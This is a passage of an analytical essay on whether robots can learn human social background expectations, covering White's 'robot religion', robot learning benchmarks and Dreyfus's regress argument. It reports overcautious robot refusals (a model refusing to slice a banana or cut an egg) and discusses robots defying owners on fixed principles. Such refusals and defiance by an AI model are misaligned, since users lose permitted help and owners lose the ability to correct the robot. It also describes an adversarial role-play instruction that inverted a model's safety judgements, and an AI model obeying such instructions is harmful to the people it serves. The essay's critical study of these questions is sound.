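2. Some brain scientists treat fit with a widely shared world as healthy, and lasting departure from it as a sign of disorder.
3. Augustine judged himself by ideals that he believed were timeless, even where they conflicted with the customs of his society.
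4. Both accounts describe error as a departure from expectation, in a mind whose lower layers change quickly and whose higher layers change slowly. They disagree about which expectations a person should try to meet.
5. If the way a brain develops settles which expectations guide a person, an engineer who understood that process could choose which kind guides a robot.

White wants engineers to build robots of each orientation and compare them, which is why he calls the alignment "variable". He doesn't try to find a compromise between the two.

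### Health as fit with a shared world

The second step comes from the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Georg Northoff. In *As without, so within* (2023), Northoff, Klar and colleagues propose that brain activity adapts to the timing and layout of the body and its surroundings. They describe three layers of neural activity, which they match to the background, middle ground and foreground of conscious experience. On White's reading, the slowest layer encodes long-lasting patterns of interaction that people share, which steady the faster layers.

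White reports that Northoff and colleagues used scalp electrodes to compare people's brain activity, and found that healthy participants had similar dynamics both at rest and during tasks. The researchers linked abnormal dynamics, as in schizophrenia and depression, to "idiosyncratic lifeworld experiences". White objects that the shared world may itself be unhealthy. Augustine thought Rome's popular values were destroying it, and a Roman whose brain was well adjusted to those values would not obviously have been healthy.

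Northoff and others have also proposed AI devices that would monitor these brain dynamics and perhaps adjust them to encourage socially attuned behaviour. White compares such a device to a heart pacemaker and worries that governments or companies could use it to police thought.

White cites *Lonely Individuals Process the World in Idiosyncratic Ways* (Baek, Hyon and colleagues, 2023) to support his worry about people who don't fit in. The researchers scanned the brains of 66 first-year university students while they watched the same 14 video clips, about an hour in total, chosen because people were likely to interpret them differently. For each of 214 brain regions, the researchers measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of students. They then split the students into two groups at the median score on a loneliness questionnaire.

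Lonely students' brain responses were unusually dissimilar to those of their peers. The difference was especially clear in the default mode network, a set of brain regions where earlier studies had linked similar responses to a shared understanding of events. It remained after the researchers controlled for demographic similarities, how many friends each student reported and which participants were friends with each other. Lonely people may therefore be right that others, even their friends, see things differently from them.

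White infers that people who find different things important will struggle to cooperate, and that the unusual person will suffer most. Baek and colleagues suggested that lonely people may not value the same aspects of a situation as their peers. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Lonely People's Divergent Thought Processes*, they also suggested that loneliness could change how people process information. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also measured loneliness, which is a poor stand-in for devotion to an ideal because a monk among other monks may be devoted without being lonely, and a lonely student may have no ideal.

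White also describes the result as a finding about the brain at rest, but the students were watching videos. Other research does link loneliness to the default mode network outside such tasks. *The default network of the human brain* reports differences associated with loneliness in the network's structure and intrinsic connectivity among participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

In a later study, *Loneliness as a modulator of intersubject neural alignment*, Jeong and Kim (2026) analysed scans of 178 people watching films. Lonely viewers responded more idiosyncratically in several regions, including the default mode network during social scenes, but their responses were more alike in others, such as the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. *Loneliness corresponds with neural representations and language use* is more relevant to the background that people take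 for granted. It found that lonelier people's neural representations of well-known celebrities differed from the group's consensus, and that they described those celebrities in more unusual language when the consensus was strong.

White is too quick to infer shared norms from a shared world. "Life-world" is Husserl's term for the ordinary world that people take for granted, including, for example, that houses have backs and that guests hint at what they want. A person can share nearly all of these expectations and still reject her society's norms. Augustine could criticise other Romans so effectively partly because he understood well what they meant and wanted. Evidence that healthy people share a life-world therefore doesn't imply that they conform, and Northoff's view may be more compatible with dissent than White suggests.

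### Augustine's two cities

Augustine (354–430) was a bishop in Roman North Africa. In his *Confessions*, he describes stealing pears and cheating at games as a youth, mostly because he could. White is interested in how Augustine came to see these acts as errors. Augustine measured himself against a moral law that he thought God had written in the human heart, not against the expectations of other boys, who admired such behaviour.

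In *The City of God*, Augustine divided humanity into two metaphorical cities. Members of the City of Man pursue their own worldly interests, while members of the City of God act now as they would in a perfectly just community, although none will live to see it on earth. White treats the cities as value orientations that anyone might have. As White reads Augustine, a few virtuous citizens made Rome great, and later generations competed for a share of what they had built until the society broke up.

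White finds many ideas from predictive processing in Augustine. Augustine wrote *si fallor, sum*, "if I err, I exist", connecting awareness of oneself with awareness of error. He also described the mind in layers, with an inner sense between the bodily senses and a higher faculty that grasps unchanging truths, such as those of mathematics. He argued that since everything people experience changes, these truths must come from something that doesn't change, namely God.

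White discusses a 2024 article by the predictive-processing theorists So, Friston and Neacsu, who explain without reference to God why abstract concepts can seem timeless. They argue that higher layers of processing filter out the details of particular objects, but that the concepts still reflect an agent's dealings with its surroundings and remain open to refinement. White accepts much of this but thinks that some ideals, once established, no longer improve through further experience. From Augustine's perspective, pressure from the world to change them is more likely to be temptation than evidence. White and Northoff disagree mostly about whether experience can still improve such ideals, since both can accept layered processing and prediction errors.

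### A toy case

Suppose, as an invented example, that a scale measures how far a household accepts leaving visitors cold to save on heating, from 0 (nobody would do it) to 10 (everybody does). Two robots start at 0, and then the household's norm moves to 10.

The first robot halves its distance from the current norm of 10 at each step, moving to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The second robot has a fixed ideal of 0 and stays there, so it is always 10 units from the norm but has no error relative to its ideal. Both robots minimise error, but relative to different targets.

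Over a few steps, a slow learner can look like a robot with a fixed ideal. If a third robot corrects only 1 per cent of the remaining distance at each step, it has moved to about 0.3 after three steps, but to 6.3 after a hundred. The slow upper layers in Tani's networks would therefore not be enough for White's purposes, because they still change and he needs something to hold the ideal in place.

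White treats the two orientations as mutually exclusive, but the mechanism doesn't require them to be. For example, a robot that gave the norm three times as much weight as its ideal would settle at 7.5.

Which robot is better depends on whether the household was right before or after the norm changed, which the arithmetic also doesn't show. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 10, and the probability that it is 0 is *p*. On average, the fixed robot will be wrong by 10(1 − *p*), and the norm-following robot, once it has caught up with the new norm, by 10*p*. The fixed robot does better only if *p* is above one half, so a designer who chooses it is betting that the original ideal is more likely to be right than the society's later opinion.

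### The project ideal

In the 2022 paper, White explains where such an ideal might come from in a person. He was replying to Mateusz Woźniak, who distinguishes "me", the self a person can observe and describe, from a supposed constant "I" that does the observing. In predictive theories, the observable self changes as errors pass up through the layers. Woźniak challenged anyone who believed in a constant "I" to show how it differed from another version of "me".

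White's answer draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought of a life as a project with a vocation. Ortega describes what a person has to become as exerting pressure on what she does now, whether or not she ever becomes it. White identifies the "I" with this pressure. A woman may be a different "me" at work, at home and in the gym, but in each place she can feel that she is getting closer to or further from the person she ought to be. The feeling is strongest when she refuses to do something everyone around her expects.

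White suggests that the project ideal forms in adolescence, when frontal brain areas used to imagine the distant future develop rapidly and become more separate from routines learned in childhood. He places the project ideal in the default mode network, which is also active when people remember their past or picture their future. In one study he cites, separate parts of this network responded to how vivid an imagined event was and to whether it was good or bad. White takes this to mean that imagining a situation and judging whether it is worth pursuing are separable processes, so a machine might be good at the first without having anything of its own to guide the second.

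White calls the project ideal a global attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states towards which a system tends to move, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. White treats each everyday role as a smaller attractor within the global one, which binds the roles together. A weakness of comparing the ideal to an attractor is that the marble reaches the bottom of the bowl, but Augustine didn't expect to reach his ideal community during his life. White's theory requires a system that settles into *pursuing* a state, which it can do without settling into the state itself.

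The "traveling bowtie" is White's version of a model by Rutger Goekoop and Roy de Kleijn. In their bowtie, many streams of sensory information converge on a narrow knot, where the brain represents a few goals, and then fan out into movements. Under prolonged stress, the highest goals collapse first because they take the most energy to maintain. In White's version, the knot can move up and down the layers depending on the situation. When the visitor says she is cold, a home robot might handle the remark at a low level by turning up the heating. If the owner has locked the thermostat, the knot would have to rise to a level where the robot could weigh the owner's wishes against its purpose of caring for everyone in the house.

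White thinks even this doesn't capture the constant pull of the ideal, so he adds an image based on Plato's cave. The cave represents conformity to social norms, and a mountain above it represents a person's highest ideal. Between them is a pool where she can see herself reflected with the mountain behind her. Goekoop and de Kleijn associate mature goals with resilience under stress, but White thinks their model provides no way to decide when a mature person should give up a principle to relieve stress and when she should bear the stress to keep it.

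The project ideal would also change what counts as an opportunity. Ramstead and colleagues explain affordances through a creature's abilities and what people expect of one another. For White, something is a real opportunity only if it helps with the agent's own project, so he prefers the term "self-affordances". A bus to a job with exploitative bosses offers a ride, but White would not count it as an opportunity for someone whose ideals the job violates.

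### Spindle neurons and adolescence

In 2024, White added a hypothesis about how the brain keeps an ideal fixed. Spindle neurons, also called von Economo neurons, are large, elongated cells found mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula, regions involved in attention, bodily feeling and social judgement. White proposes that their long connections link the routines of childhood to the ideas about self and society that develop in adolescence. They would hold a person's ideal situation alongside her present one, so that she could feel the difference. Experience could make the ideal more precise, but material interaction would do little to replace it. People whose connections developed differently would have different orientations and find each other's accounts of life mistaken.

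The evidence for this is thin. No title in White's reference list concerns spindle neurons, and the 2022 paper explains the project ideal without mentioning them. He does cite research linking parents' religiosity to differences in the connectivity of their adolescent children's anterior cingulate, but not to differences in areas that encode immediate reward. This fits the idea that religious children learn to value distant rewards. But religious families differ from others in many ways, and a correlation with parents' religiosity doesn't show that a child's values have become fixed.

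Research on spindle neurons offers mixed support for White's hypothesis. In 2010, John Allman and colleagues reported that these cells begin to appear shortly before birth and become more numerous during the first eight months of life. This gives no particular reason to look to adolescence, though it doesn't refute White, whose hypothesis concerns connections that might mature much later. In his favour, one form of frontotemporal dementia destroys many of these cells early on, and patients with it often lose concern for other people. This suggests that the cells, or the circuits they belong to, contribute to caring about others, but not that they store a lifelong ideal.

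Augustine's own life is an awkward example because he converted to Christianity at 31, long after adolescence. White can reply that Augustine had been pursuing unchanging principles all along without realising it, and that his conversion brought his habits into line with them. That may be true, but if a dramatic change in adult values can count as the discovery of an older orientation, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

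An engineer could build a program that stores an ideal in connections that later learning doesn't alter, even if no human brain works this way. The hypothesis that human brains do work this way matters more to White's claim that robots could acquire values by a process like ours.

White's two papers propose ensouled robots but don't report building any. Wirkuttis and Tani's leading robot shows that part of the mechanism works, but the habit it kept to was only a trained preference for one arm movement over another. White suggests experiments in which some robots would develop attachments to distant ideals "through love for humanity" and others would adapt to passing norms. He also suggests that researchers could check a robot's orientation by stimulating its artificial spindle connections, but he doesn't explain how they would interpret the response.

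### What robot religion is for

White uses "robot religion" to mean practices that would keep a robot committed to its highest aims. He describes prayer as a kind of rehearsal in which a person recalls her ideal, assesses how far she is from it and makes the ideal more precise. None of this requires the robot to believe in God.

White would train a robot on unchanging ethical principles alongside ordinary tasks. The robot would then periodically go offline for "rumination", looking for cooperative and nonviolent ways to move away from unjust norms. He compares rumination to prayer and to adolescents' habit of imagining an audience for their lives. A home robot might, for example, review the evening when the owner locked the thermostat and consider whether it could have looked after the visitor without deceiving or defying the owner.

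Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old examples into the new training. Regularly rehearsing ethical principles might protect them in the same way, including any that are mistaken.

White also thinks of religious institutions as a technology for stabilising personalities around long-term values. He compares Augustine's entry into the Church to adopting Northoff's pacemaker, since both regulate a mind from outside. The comparison is surprising because White objects to the pacemaker. He could say that the Church directed Augustine towards an ideal, while the device would direct people towards whatever is currently normal. Augustine also chose to convert, after years of argument with himself, whereas a robot whose designer had selected its ideal and rituals would not have made that choice.

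Drexel, in *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, argues that AI laboratories should take an interest in religious commitment because it is good at shaping behaviour. *Religious Persistence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately proposes giving AI the durability of religion. One commenter replied that believers quite often act against their religion's stated values, and doubted that religion helps people keep to their values. The author answered that the aim was to copy religion's durable features without its habits of reasoning. But if the commenter is right, the durable features may be the membership and the ceremonies, and an engineer who copied them could get a robot that performed the rituals reliably but did not act on the values.

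White's robot would practise religion because its designers had arranged for it to develop that way. Jung, in *Are Religious Machines Possible?*, suggests that an AI with human-level intelligence and self-awareness might turn to religious behaviour to cope with its own finitude. White's proposal doesn't depend on this.

### Who chooses the ideal

White began with the problem that people's values differ. He says that the choice of a robot's aims will be "within designer control" once researchers understand the underlying dynamics, but that control doesn't solve the problem. Somebody still has to decide whether the home robot should put guests before economy, or obedience to the owner before both, and being able to make that choice doesn't establish that designers should be the ones to make it.

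White associates the highest ideals with principles against harming people, lying to them or using them merely as a means, and with Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an imagined community in which everyone follows these principles. Many people would accept the principles in the abstract but disagree about whether a white lie to a frightened visitor breaks one of them, or whether a robot may override an owner to prevent harm.

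The 2022 paper suggests a different answer, in which a robot's ideal organises itself during a period like adolescence. This would partly meet Froese and Ziemke's complaint that a robot's goals belong to its designer. White also thinks that robots built in this way could have free will and should receive rights comparable to ours. But the more an ideal results from the robot's own development, the less its designers can guarantee what it will be. Human adolescents with caring parents sometimes adopt terrible ideals. If designers control the process tightly enough to prevent this, the ideal is again open to the objection that it is really theirs.

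### If a fixed ideal is wrong

Augustine illustrates the danger as well as the attraction of unchanging values. He was sincerely trying to follow a timeless moral law when he accepted slavery as a punishment for sin and came to defend the use of state force to bring the Donatists, a rival Christian movement, back into his Church. White would presumably reject both positions, since he wants his robots to look for non-coercive solutions.

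White's main reply is that robots without such ideals would be more dangerous. They might pursue short-sighted and selfish interests, for instance through deception, and people have been consistently bad at protecting their own long-term interests. He also follows Augustine in saying that people who act on principle against their society sometimes anticipate a correction it needs. This is often true of the dissenters later generations admire, but people remember them because they turned out to be right, and many fanatics have felt just as certain.

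White thinks that ethical ideals, like logical truths, increase certainty and so make it easier for people to coordinate. They can do this only if people have the same ideals, and even then people can coordinate on a mistake. In the 2022 paper, he connects project ideals with "evolutionary goals", meaning the long-term survival and flourishing of whole populations. This raises a familiar worry that if evolution shaped our moral convictions because they helped our ancestors reproduce, we may have little reason to think they are true. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such worries raise basic difficulties even for stating what AI should align with. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, which, judging by its name, gives weight to several moral views rather than trusting one completely. A robot with one unchangeable ideal would take nearly the opposite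 approach.

A mix of robots that adapt to norms and robots that don't might be safer than either kind alone. White wants to respect "variable capacities" for holding values, and his experiments would include both kinds. Adaptive robots might notice when a fixed ideal was causing harm, and robots with fixed ideals might resist when a norm became cruel. White doesn't develop this idea, and it would work only if neither group could overpower the other.

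People also might not recognise a justified refusal. Suppose the home robot won't turn the heating down and says that its principles forbid it. White, again following Augustine, says that a good act can deserve condemnation by ordinary standards because the agent's intention and circumstances may be obscure to others. By the same reasoning, the owner could not tell from the refusal alone whether the robot was a conscientious objector or faulty.

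White could reply that his robots would not be completely rigid. Experience can make an ideal more precise, and Augustine allowed for "a kind of death of the soul" in which a person abandons an old way of life for a better one. A robot might therefore keep a general ideal, such as love of one's neighbour, and go on learning what it requires. This is the most attractive version of the proposal, but fixing the ideal then guarantees much less, since Augustine believed in loving his neighbour and still accepted slavery. Someone would need to be able to correct the robot when it misunderstood its ideal, and the robot would need a way to distinguish that correction from temptation.

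## The case that the background can be learned from human text and video

Even a robot that cared about people would have to work out what someone wants when she says it's cold in here. Human text and video contain an enormous number of such moments. In novels, one character complains of the cold and another shuts the window. In home videos, people carry full cups level and step round a sleeping dog. People rarely state the expectations behind such behaviour, but those expectations shape what they write and do. Many roboticists now hope that a large enough model can learn the background from these records without living through the situations they show.

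Training a model to predict text may teach it background expectations, because a model predicting what follows the complaint in the novel will do better if it has learned how complaints, hosts and windows are related. Nobody has to write that connection down, so the approach avoids Hubert Dreyfus's doubts about stating common sense as facts and rules. But a model can also predict quite well by using shortcuts, such as always following "cold" with "heating". And people seldom write down what everybody knows, so the most widely shared expectations may appear least in text. Video should help, because hardly anyone writes that a cup needs something under it, but films of kitchens often show people putting cups on surfaces.

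### From web pages to motor commands

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google announced the first, RT-2, in July 2023. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did, although she was not in the robot training data. The model had learned what she looks like from the internet and connected that to a movement of the arm.

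Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. They started with a network of about four billion parameters that Google had already trained on text and images. They added a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movements. They trained the system on recordings of many different robots at work, first-person videos of people doing chores, and questions about pictures from the web.

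The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt such as "peel vegetables". The action expert refines random numbers into a sequence of 50 motor commands in five passes. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so the sequence covers one second of movement. The robot performs the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer sequence.

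Training adjusts the network to increase the average of this quantity over the recordings:

log P(recorded movement | recent images and joint positions, prompt)

The model learns to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next in those circumstances, and the formula has no term for whether anyone got what they wanted.

Recordings of mixed quality are a problem for this method. If half the demonstrators carried a cup to the left of a vase and half to the right, a model that averaged them would carry it into the vase. Ai and colleagues therefore have people mark mistakes in the recordings and score how well the robot did the task from 1 to 5. These labels become part of the prompt. When the robot performs a task, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes, so the robot's standard of good work comes from the people who scored the recordings.

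### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying items and wiping up spills. They report a high success rate, well above that of two earlier models. π0.7 was also better at unusual requests like "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", which requires knowing what people do with spoons.

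In another test, the researchers told the robot to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what it had seen in training. π0.7 complied much more often than its predecessors, which often repeated what they had seen despite the instruction, so Ai and colleagues count this as progress. That is reasonable for a test of following language. But a person told to throw away the plates would probably ask whether the speaker meant it, so a robot can do better on this test while behaving less like someone who shares our expectations.

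Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, published more detailed results for its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the test, in which robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly completed the task or a person stepped in for safety. The robots succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for an identical model trained only on data for the three tasks. The difference came from earlier training on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. Helix 2.5 did not start from a model trained on text and images, so its results are unusually direct evidence of what recordings of behaviour can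 teach.

The gap probably exaggerates how much more competent the robot became at each step. Suppose the tidying task followed the overall averages, with 14 toys to pick up and an equal, independent chance of success with each. A robot that handled 96 per cent of toys correctly would clear the room 56 per cent of the time, and one that handled 84 per cent correctly would do so 9 per cent of the time. A modest improvement with each toy could therefore mean six times as many finished rooms. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the results come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

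It isn't clear that watching people is enough. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that human video improved a robot's performance only after the model had trained on sufficiently varied robot data. An enactivist might say that the robot needed bodily experience of its own before it could learn from ours. A more ordinary explanation is that a hand and a gripper look different, and the model needs many examples before it can relate the two.

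None of this involves much tact, but *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration that comes a little closer to the cold room. The team connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a humanoid robot with a small set of ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening drawers. In a kitchen that was new to the robot, a person said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" Without being told where the medicine was, the robot searched its stored images of the room, found the right drawer and handed over the pills. Unlike the remark about the cold, though, the request stated what the person wanted. A good carer would also want to know whose pills they were and whether the person had already taken them. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the team had shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, with long pauses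 while the model computed its next action.

### Choosing the fitting action

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests social expectations more directly, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. A model has to choose the most fitting of five actions and the best justification for it, and identify which of the actions would be sensible at all. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Walking straight in to help is risky and walking away is unkind, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

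People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, managed 53.7 per cent. Always picking the same option would have scored 25.3 per cent. Rezaei and colleagues also gave some models the questions alone, or with a written description in place of the video:

| | Question only | With written description | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
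| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | not given | 53.7% |
| People | not given | not given | 92.4% |

These scores are from models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries are much more capable, so we can't tell from the table how large the gap is now.

Rezaei and colleagues took two sensible steps to make the test hard and fair, but both widened the gap, so even in 2025 it did not measure how much of the background the models lacked. They used language models to remove questions that could be answered without the video, which would have taken out many of the expectations that models had already learned from text. They also had two people check every question and settled disagreements themselves, which left questions on which people tend to agree. All the annotators lived in the United States, and someone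 from elsewhere might disagree with some of the answers.

The researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to poor judgement about norms and under 25 per cent to misperceiving the scene. In the better models, a larger share of the errors came from wrongly prioritising one norm over another, which was also a common human error.

Rezaei and colleagues suggest that models do badly because they learn from web data, where examples of people reasoning about norms in physical situations are rare, while people learn through trial, error and other people's reactions. One of their experiments supports the point about rarity. When they gave GPT-4o five relevant examples from elsewhere in the benchmark, its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3. Apparently, a few relevant examples can supply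 some of what the model lacked.

The written descriptions helped much less than the videos did. The researchers take this as proof that language is fundamentally limited in conveying information such as spatial relations and visible emotion. But a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, and a novelist might have noticed more. Still, the result suggests that a robot trained on video could learn things about a living room that ordinary captions leave out.

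### Rules drawn from accidents

Video also has a gap, because people avoid many dangerous situations before there is anything to film. Few recordings show a toddler alone beside a lit stove. Hospitals, however, record what happens when ordinary caution fails. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used such reports for part of ASIMOV, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind.

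The reports come from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. A language model turned them into short scenes, such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline who considers not using the guard. For other questions, an image generator added hazards to ordinary pictures of homes and offices. The models being tested then had to label whether an instruction was undesirable in its context. For example, grasping a chainsaw to cut a table leg is acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

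People voted on 1,140 of the test's answers, and a model's score is how often it agreed with the vote. On the injury questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7. On the whole benchmark, Gemini scored 83.6 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. Laboratories have since replaced both models, so these early 2025 scores are a baseline and don't measure current robots.

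Sermanet and colleagues also tried to improve the scores with robot constitutions, lists of plain-language rules placed at the start of a model's prompt. A model wrote most of the rules from the hazardous pictures, for example "I should avoid dropping objects from a height." It then looked for situations where a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover them. The best version overall scored 87.7 per cent. It had 128 rules, which the amendments had lengthened to nearly 300,000 characters.

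A two-rule constitution built around the idea of a good person scored 88.8, so a good score under normal conditions did not require very long rules. The short version presumably worked because the model had already learned from people's writing what a good person would do, and the rules only had to refer to that knowledge.

The researchers easily inverted this knowledge by telling the model to play an adversary that considers good things bad and bad things good. They also told it to obey its constitution if it had one. Without a constitution, its score fell from 83.6 to 33.6 per cent. With the "good person" rules it scored 61.3 per cent, and with the 128 amended rules 80.9 per cent. Specific rules held up because a rule about dropping objects means much the same even when good and bad are swapped.

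In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. People know that bananas bruise and that this is no reason not to slice one. Recipes often mention slicing bananas without adding that their softness doesn't matter. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that constitutions only work in combination with common sense. In another case, the model classed an egg as a living thing and rejected cutting it. The researchers count this as a moral judgement on which people differ.

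### The objection that the meaning is borrowed

Enactivists can accept all these results and would still say that a model's apparent understanding belongs to the people who made its data. A cook can learn from a recipe to let dough rest, but the recipe doesn't understand dough. Its meaning comes from the people who write and read it, which philosophers following Searle call derived intentionality. Similarly, a model connects "cold" with shutting windows because people who had shivered wrote about it. A robot using that model would inherit the results of their concern but would not be concerned itself. On the life-based view, nothing can matter to the robot because it has nothing at stake.

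Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 about systems that learn only from text. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander faces a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has never seen a stick or a bear. The argument is much weaker against a robot like π0.7, which connects "spoon" with what spoons look like and how to pick them up, though such a robot can still lack a reason to care whether anybody gets their soup.

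One counter-reply is that children also get most of their culture's expectations from other people, as Ramstead and colleagues describe. No child invents the meaning of "cold", or the rule that guests hint at what they want instead of asking for it. If expectations learned from others could never become the learner's own, no person's background would be their own either.

Enactivists can answer that a child is cold before she has a word for it. Other people teach her a name and manners for something that already matters to her. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's research on a child blind from birth, published in 1985, illustrates how this can work. The child learned the word "look" entirely from sighted people, but she attached it to her own way of exploring things. When somebody told her to look up, she reached up with her hands.

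Defenders of learned models can use the same case. The girl lacked the experience that gives "look" its usual meaning, but she still used the word sensibly with the body she had. A robot might do something similar with "cold" by linking the word to thermometer readings and to what people do in chilly rooms. The robot would still have no need of its own for warmth or anything else.

The objection therefore combines a complaint about where the robot's expectations came from with one about whether anything matters to it. The comparison with children is a good answer to the first complaint but not the second, because children have needs regardless of who taught them to talk. But calling the robot's meaning "borrowed" adds little to the argument that only living things have concerns, and gives people who were unconvinced by that argument no new reason to accept it.

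### Observations that would favour each side

Experiments could settle some disagreements about learning. If a model learns the background from text and video, it should make the most mistakes in situations that people rarely record, including those too obvious for anyone to describe. Researchers could test this with pairs of tasks that people find equally easy, where one is often written about or filmed and the other almost never is. They might compare handing someone a cup of tea with noticing that she is holding a baby and has no free hand to take it.

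If a model failed mostly at the unrecorded tasks, that would fit both views, since an enactivist also expects trouble when there is nobody to copy. Researchers could then add recordings of some of those tasks and test the model on the others. If its mistakes soon became rare across all such tasks, that would favour the view that the background can be learned from data. If it improved only on close copies of the new recordings, however many researchers added, the enactivist would have much better evidence that something besides data was missing.

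The evidence so far leans towards the view that the background can be learned from data. GPT-4o improved when given relevant precedents, and Figure's robots improved greatly after training on recordings of ordinary behaviour. Figure already pays people to record things they would never think to describe. Its *Introducing Index* claims that contributors upload 4.9 years of human work every day and that generalisation is a "data problem". But folding towels involves few of the background expectations that Garfinkel's students violated when they behaved like lodgers, and GPT-4o scored far below people even with the precedents.

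Some situations have no human record, such as how a considerate humanoid robot behaves in a bedroom at night. A nurse who stands quietly by the bed may reassure a patient, whereas a robot that did the same might terrify them. People and robots would have to develop new expectations together, and a model that had learned only the old ones would need to detect that they no longer fitted. If robots handled such situations well from the start, that would be strong evidence that they had learned more than precedents.

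The stakes complaint needs different tests. In the adversary experiment, a few sentences reversed the model's judgements about harm, which seems to support the enactivists. But the model was following instructions, and a kind person could also answer a quiz as a villain if asked. A better test would check whether a robot kept protecting people when instructions, rewards and the behaviour of those around it all pushed the other way. Such a robot would at least have stable dispositions, though their stability might come from training and not from anything mattering to it.

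Some enactivists would say that even a robot that never made a social mistake understood nothing, because it would not be alive. They would hold this view whatever the EgoNormia scores were, so they can't use those scores or the banana as evidence for it.

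## Whether the background can be put into a formal model

The robots in those 30 homes run on arithmetic, so in one sense engineers have already put part of the background into a formal model. Philosophers who doubt that anyone could do this often mean something different by it, so this section separates three claims. The rule claim is that people could write the background down as facts and rules for a machine to apply. The learning claim is that a system with a complete formal description, such as a neural network, could learn the background even if nobody could state what it had learned as rules. The explanation claim is that the formal description would explain why things mean what they do to the system.

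Someone can accept the learning claim and reject the other two. A trained network is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and none of the numbers is about guests.

### Dreyfus's regress

Early AI researchers mostly relied on the rule claim. Dreyfus (1972) argued against it in *What Computers Can't Do*, partly with a translation problem from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought they were relying on facts about the sizes of boxes and writing pens, and that people know too many such facts for a computer to store. Marvin Minsky thought a programmer could supply some simple physics instead. Dreyfus replied that the significance of facts about size depends on the situation. If somebody whispers the sentence in a James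 Bond film, the box may well be inside a fountain pen.

A program therefore has to recognise the situation. Dreyfus's argument that it can't goes roughly as follows:

1. Indefinitely many facts might bear on what somebody means, so a program has to select the relevant ones.
2. Which facts are relevant depends on the context.
3. A program can recognise a context only by its features, such as how many people are present or what day it is. But indefinitely many features might matter here too, and each could point to several different contexts.
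4. To select and interpret these features, the program needs a broader context, which it must also recognise by its features.
5. This regress stops only if some features have the same significance in every context, or if there is an ultimate context that the program doesn't have to recognise.

Adding rules for choosing the context doesn't help, because the program would need further rules for when to apply them.

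Dreyfus said that nobody had found any features with the same significance everywhere. He thought there was something like an ultimate context, the human form of life, but people take it for granted rather than recognise it from a list of features. An engineer who tried to write it down would have to pick out what is significant in human life from everything else, which is the problem she started with.

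People seem to escape the regress because they never start from nothing. When the visitor mentions the cold in the middle of an evening, her host already has a sense of what matters from the moment before. Dreyfus considered whether this could be programmed, and objected that the regress would then run backwards in time, since each context would come from an earlier one and the program would still need a first. Babies begin with inborn responses to things like nipples and smiles. He granted that a machine might start in a similar way and learn, though he knew of no AI researchers who were trying it. But he thought this left a dilemma, because either fixed responses to fixed features are enough, and adults aren't really flexible, or they aren't enough, and nobody has explained how a child gets beyond them.

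This is the weakest part of the argument. A feature can begin with a fixed significance and gradually lose it. A baby may smile back at everyone, then learn that her brother smiles just before he takes her toys. There needn't be a first moment at which she has a context, just as there was no first day on which people in Rome spoke Italian. In 1972 Dreyfus could fairly say that nobody understood how this change happens, but that doesn't show that a machine couldn't undergo it. The success of large learned models suggests that some machines can.

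The regress is therefore a strong argument against the rule claim but a weak one against the learning claim. Dreyfus limited his own conclusion in a similar way. He denied that anyone could analyse human behaviour as manipulating separate facts according to rules, but he distinguished that kind of analysis from describing behaviour with the laws of physics, which are also formal.

### The robot, the battery and the bomb

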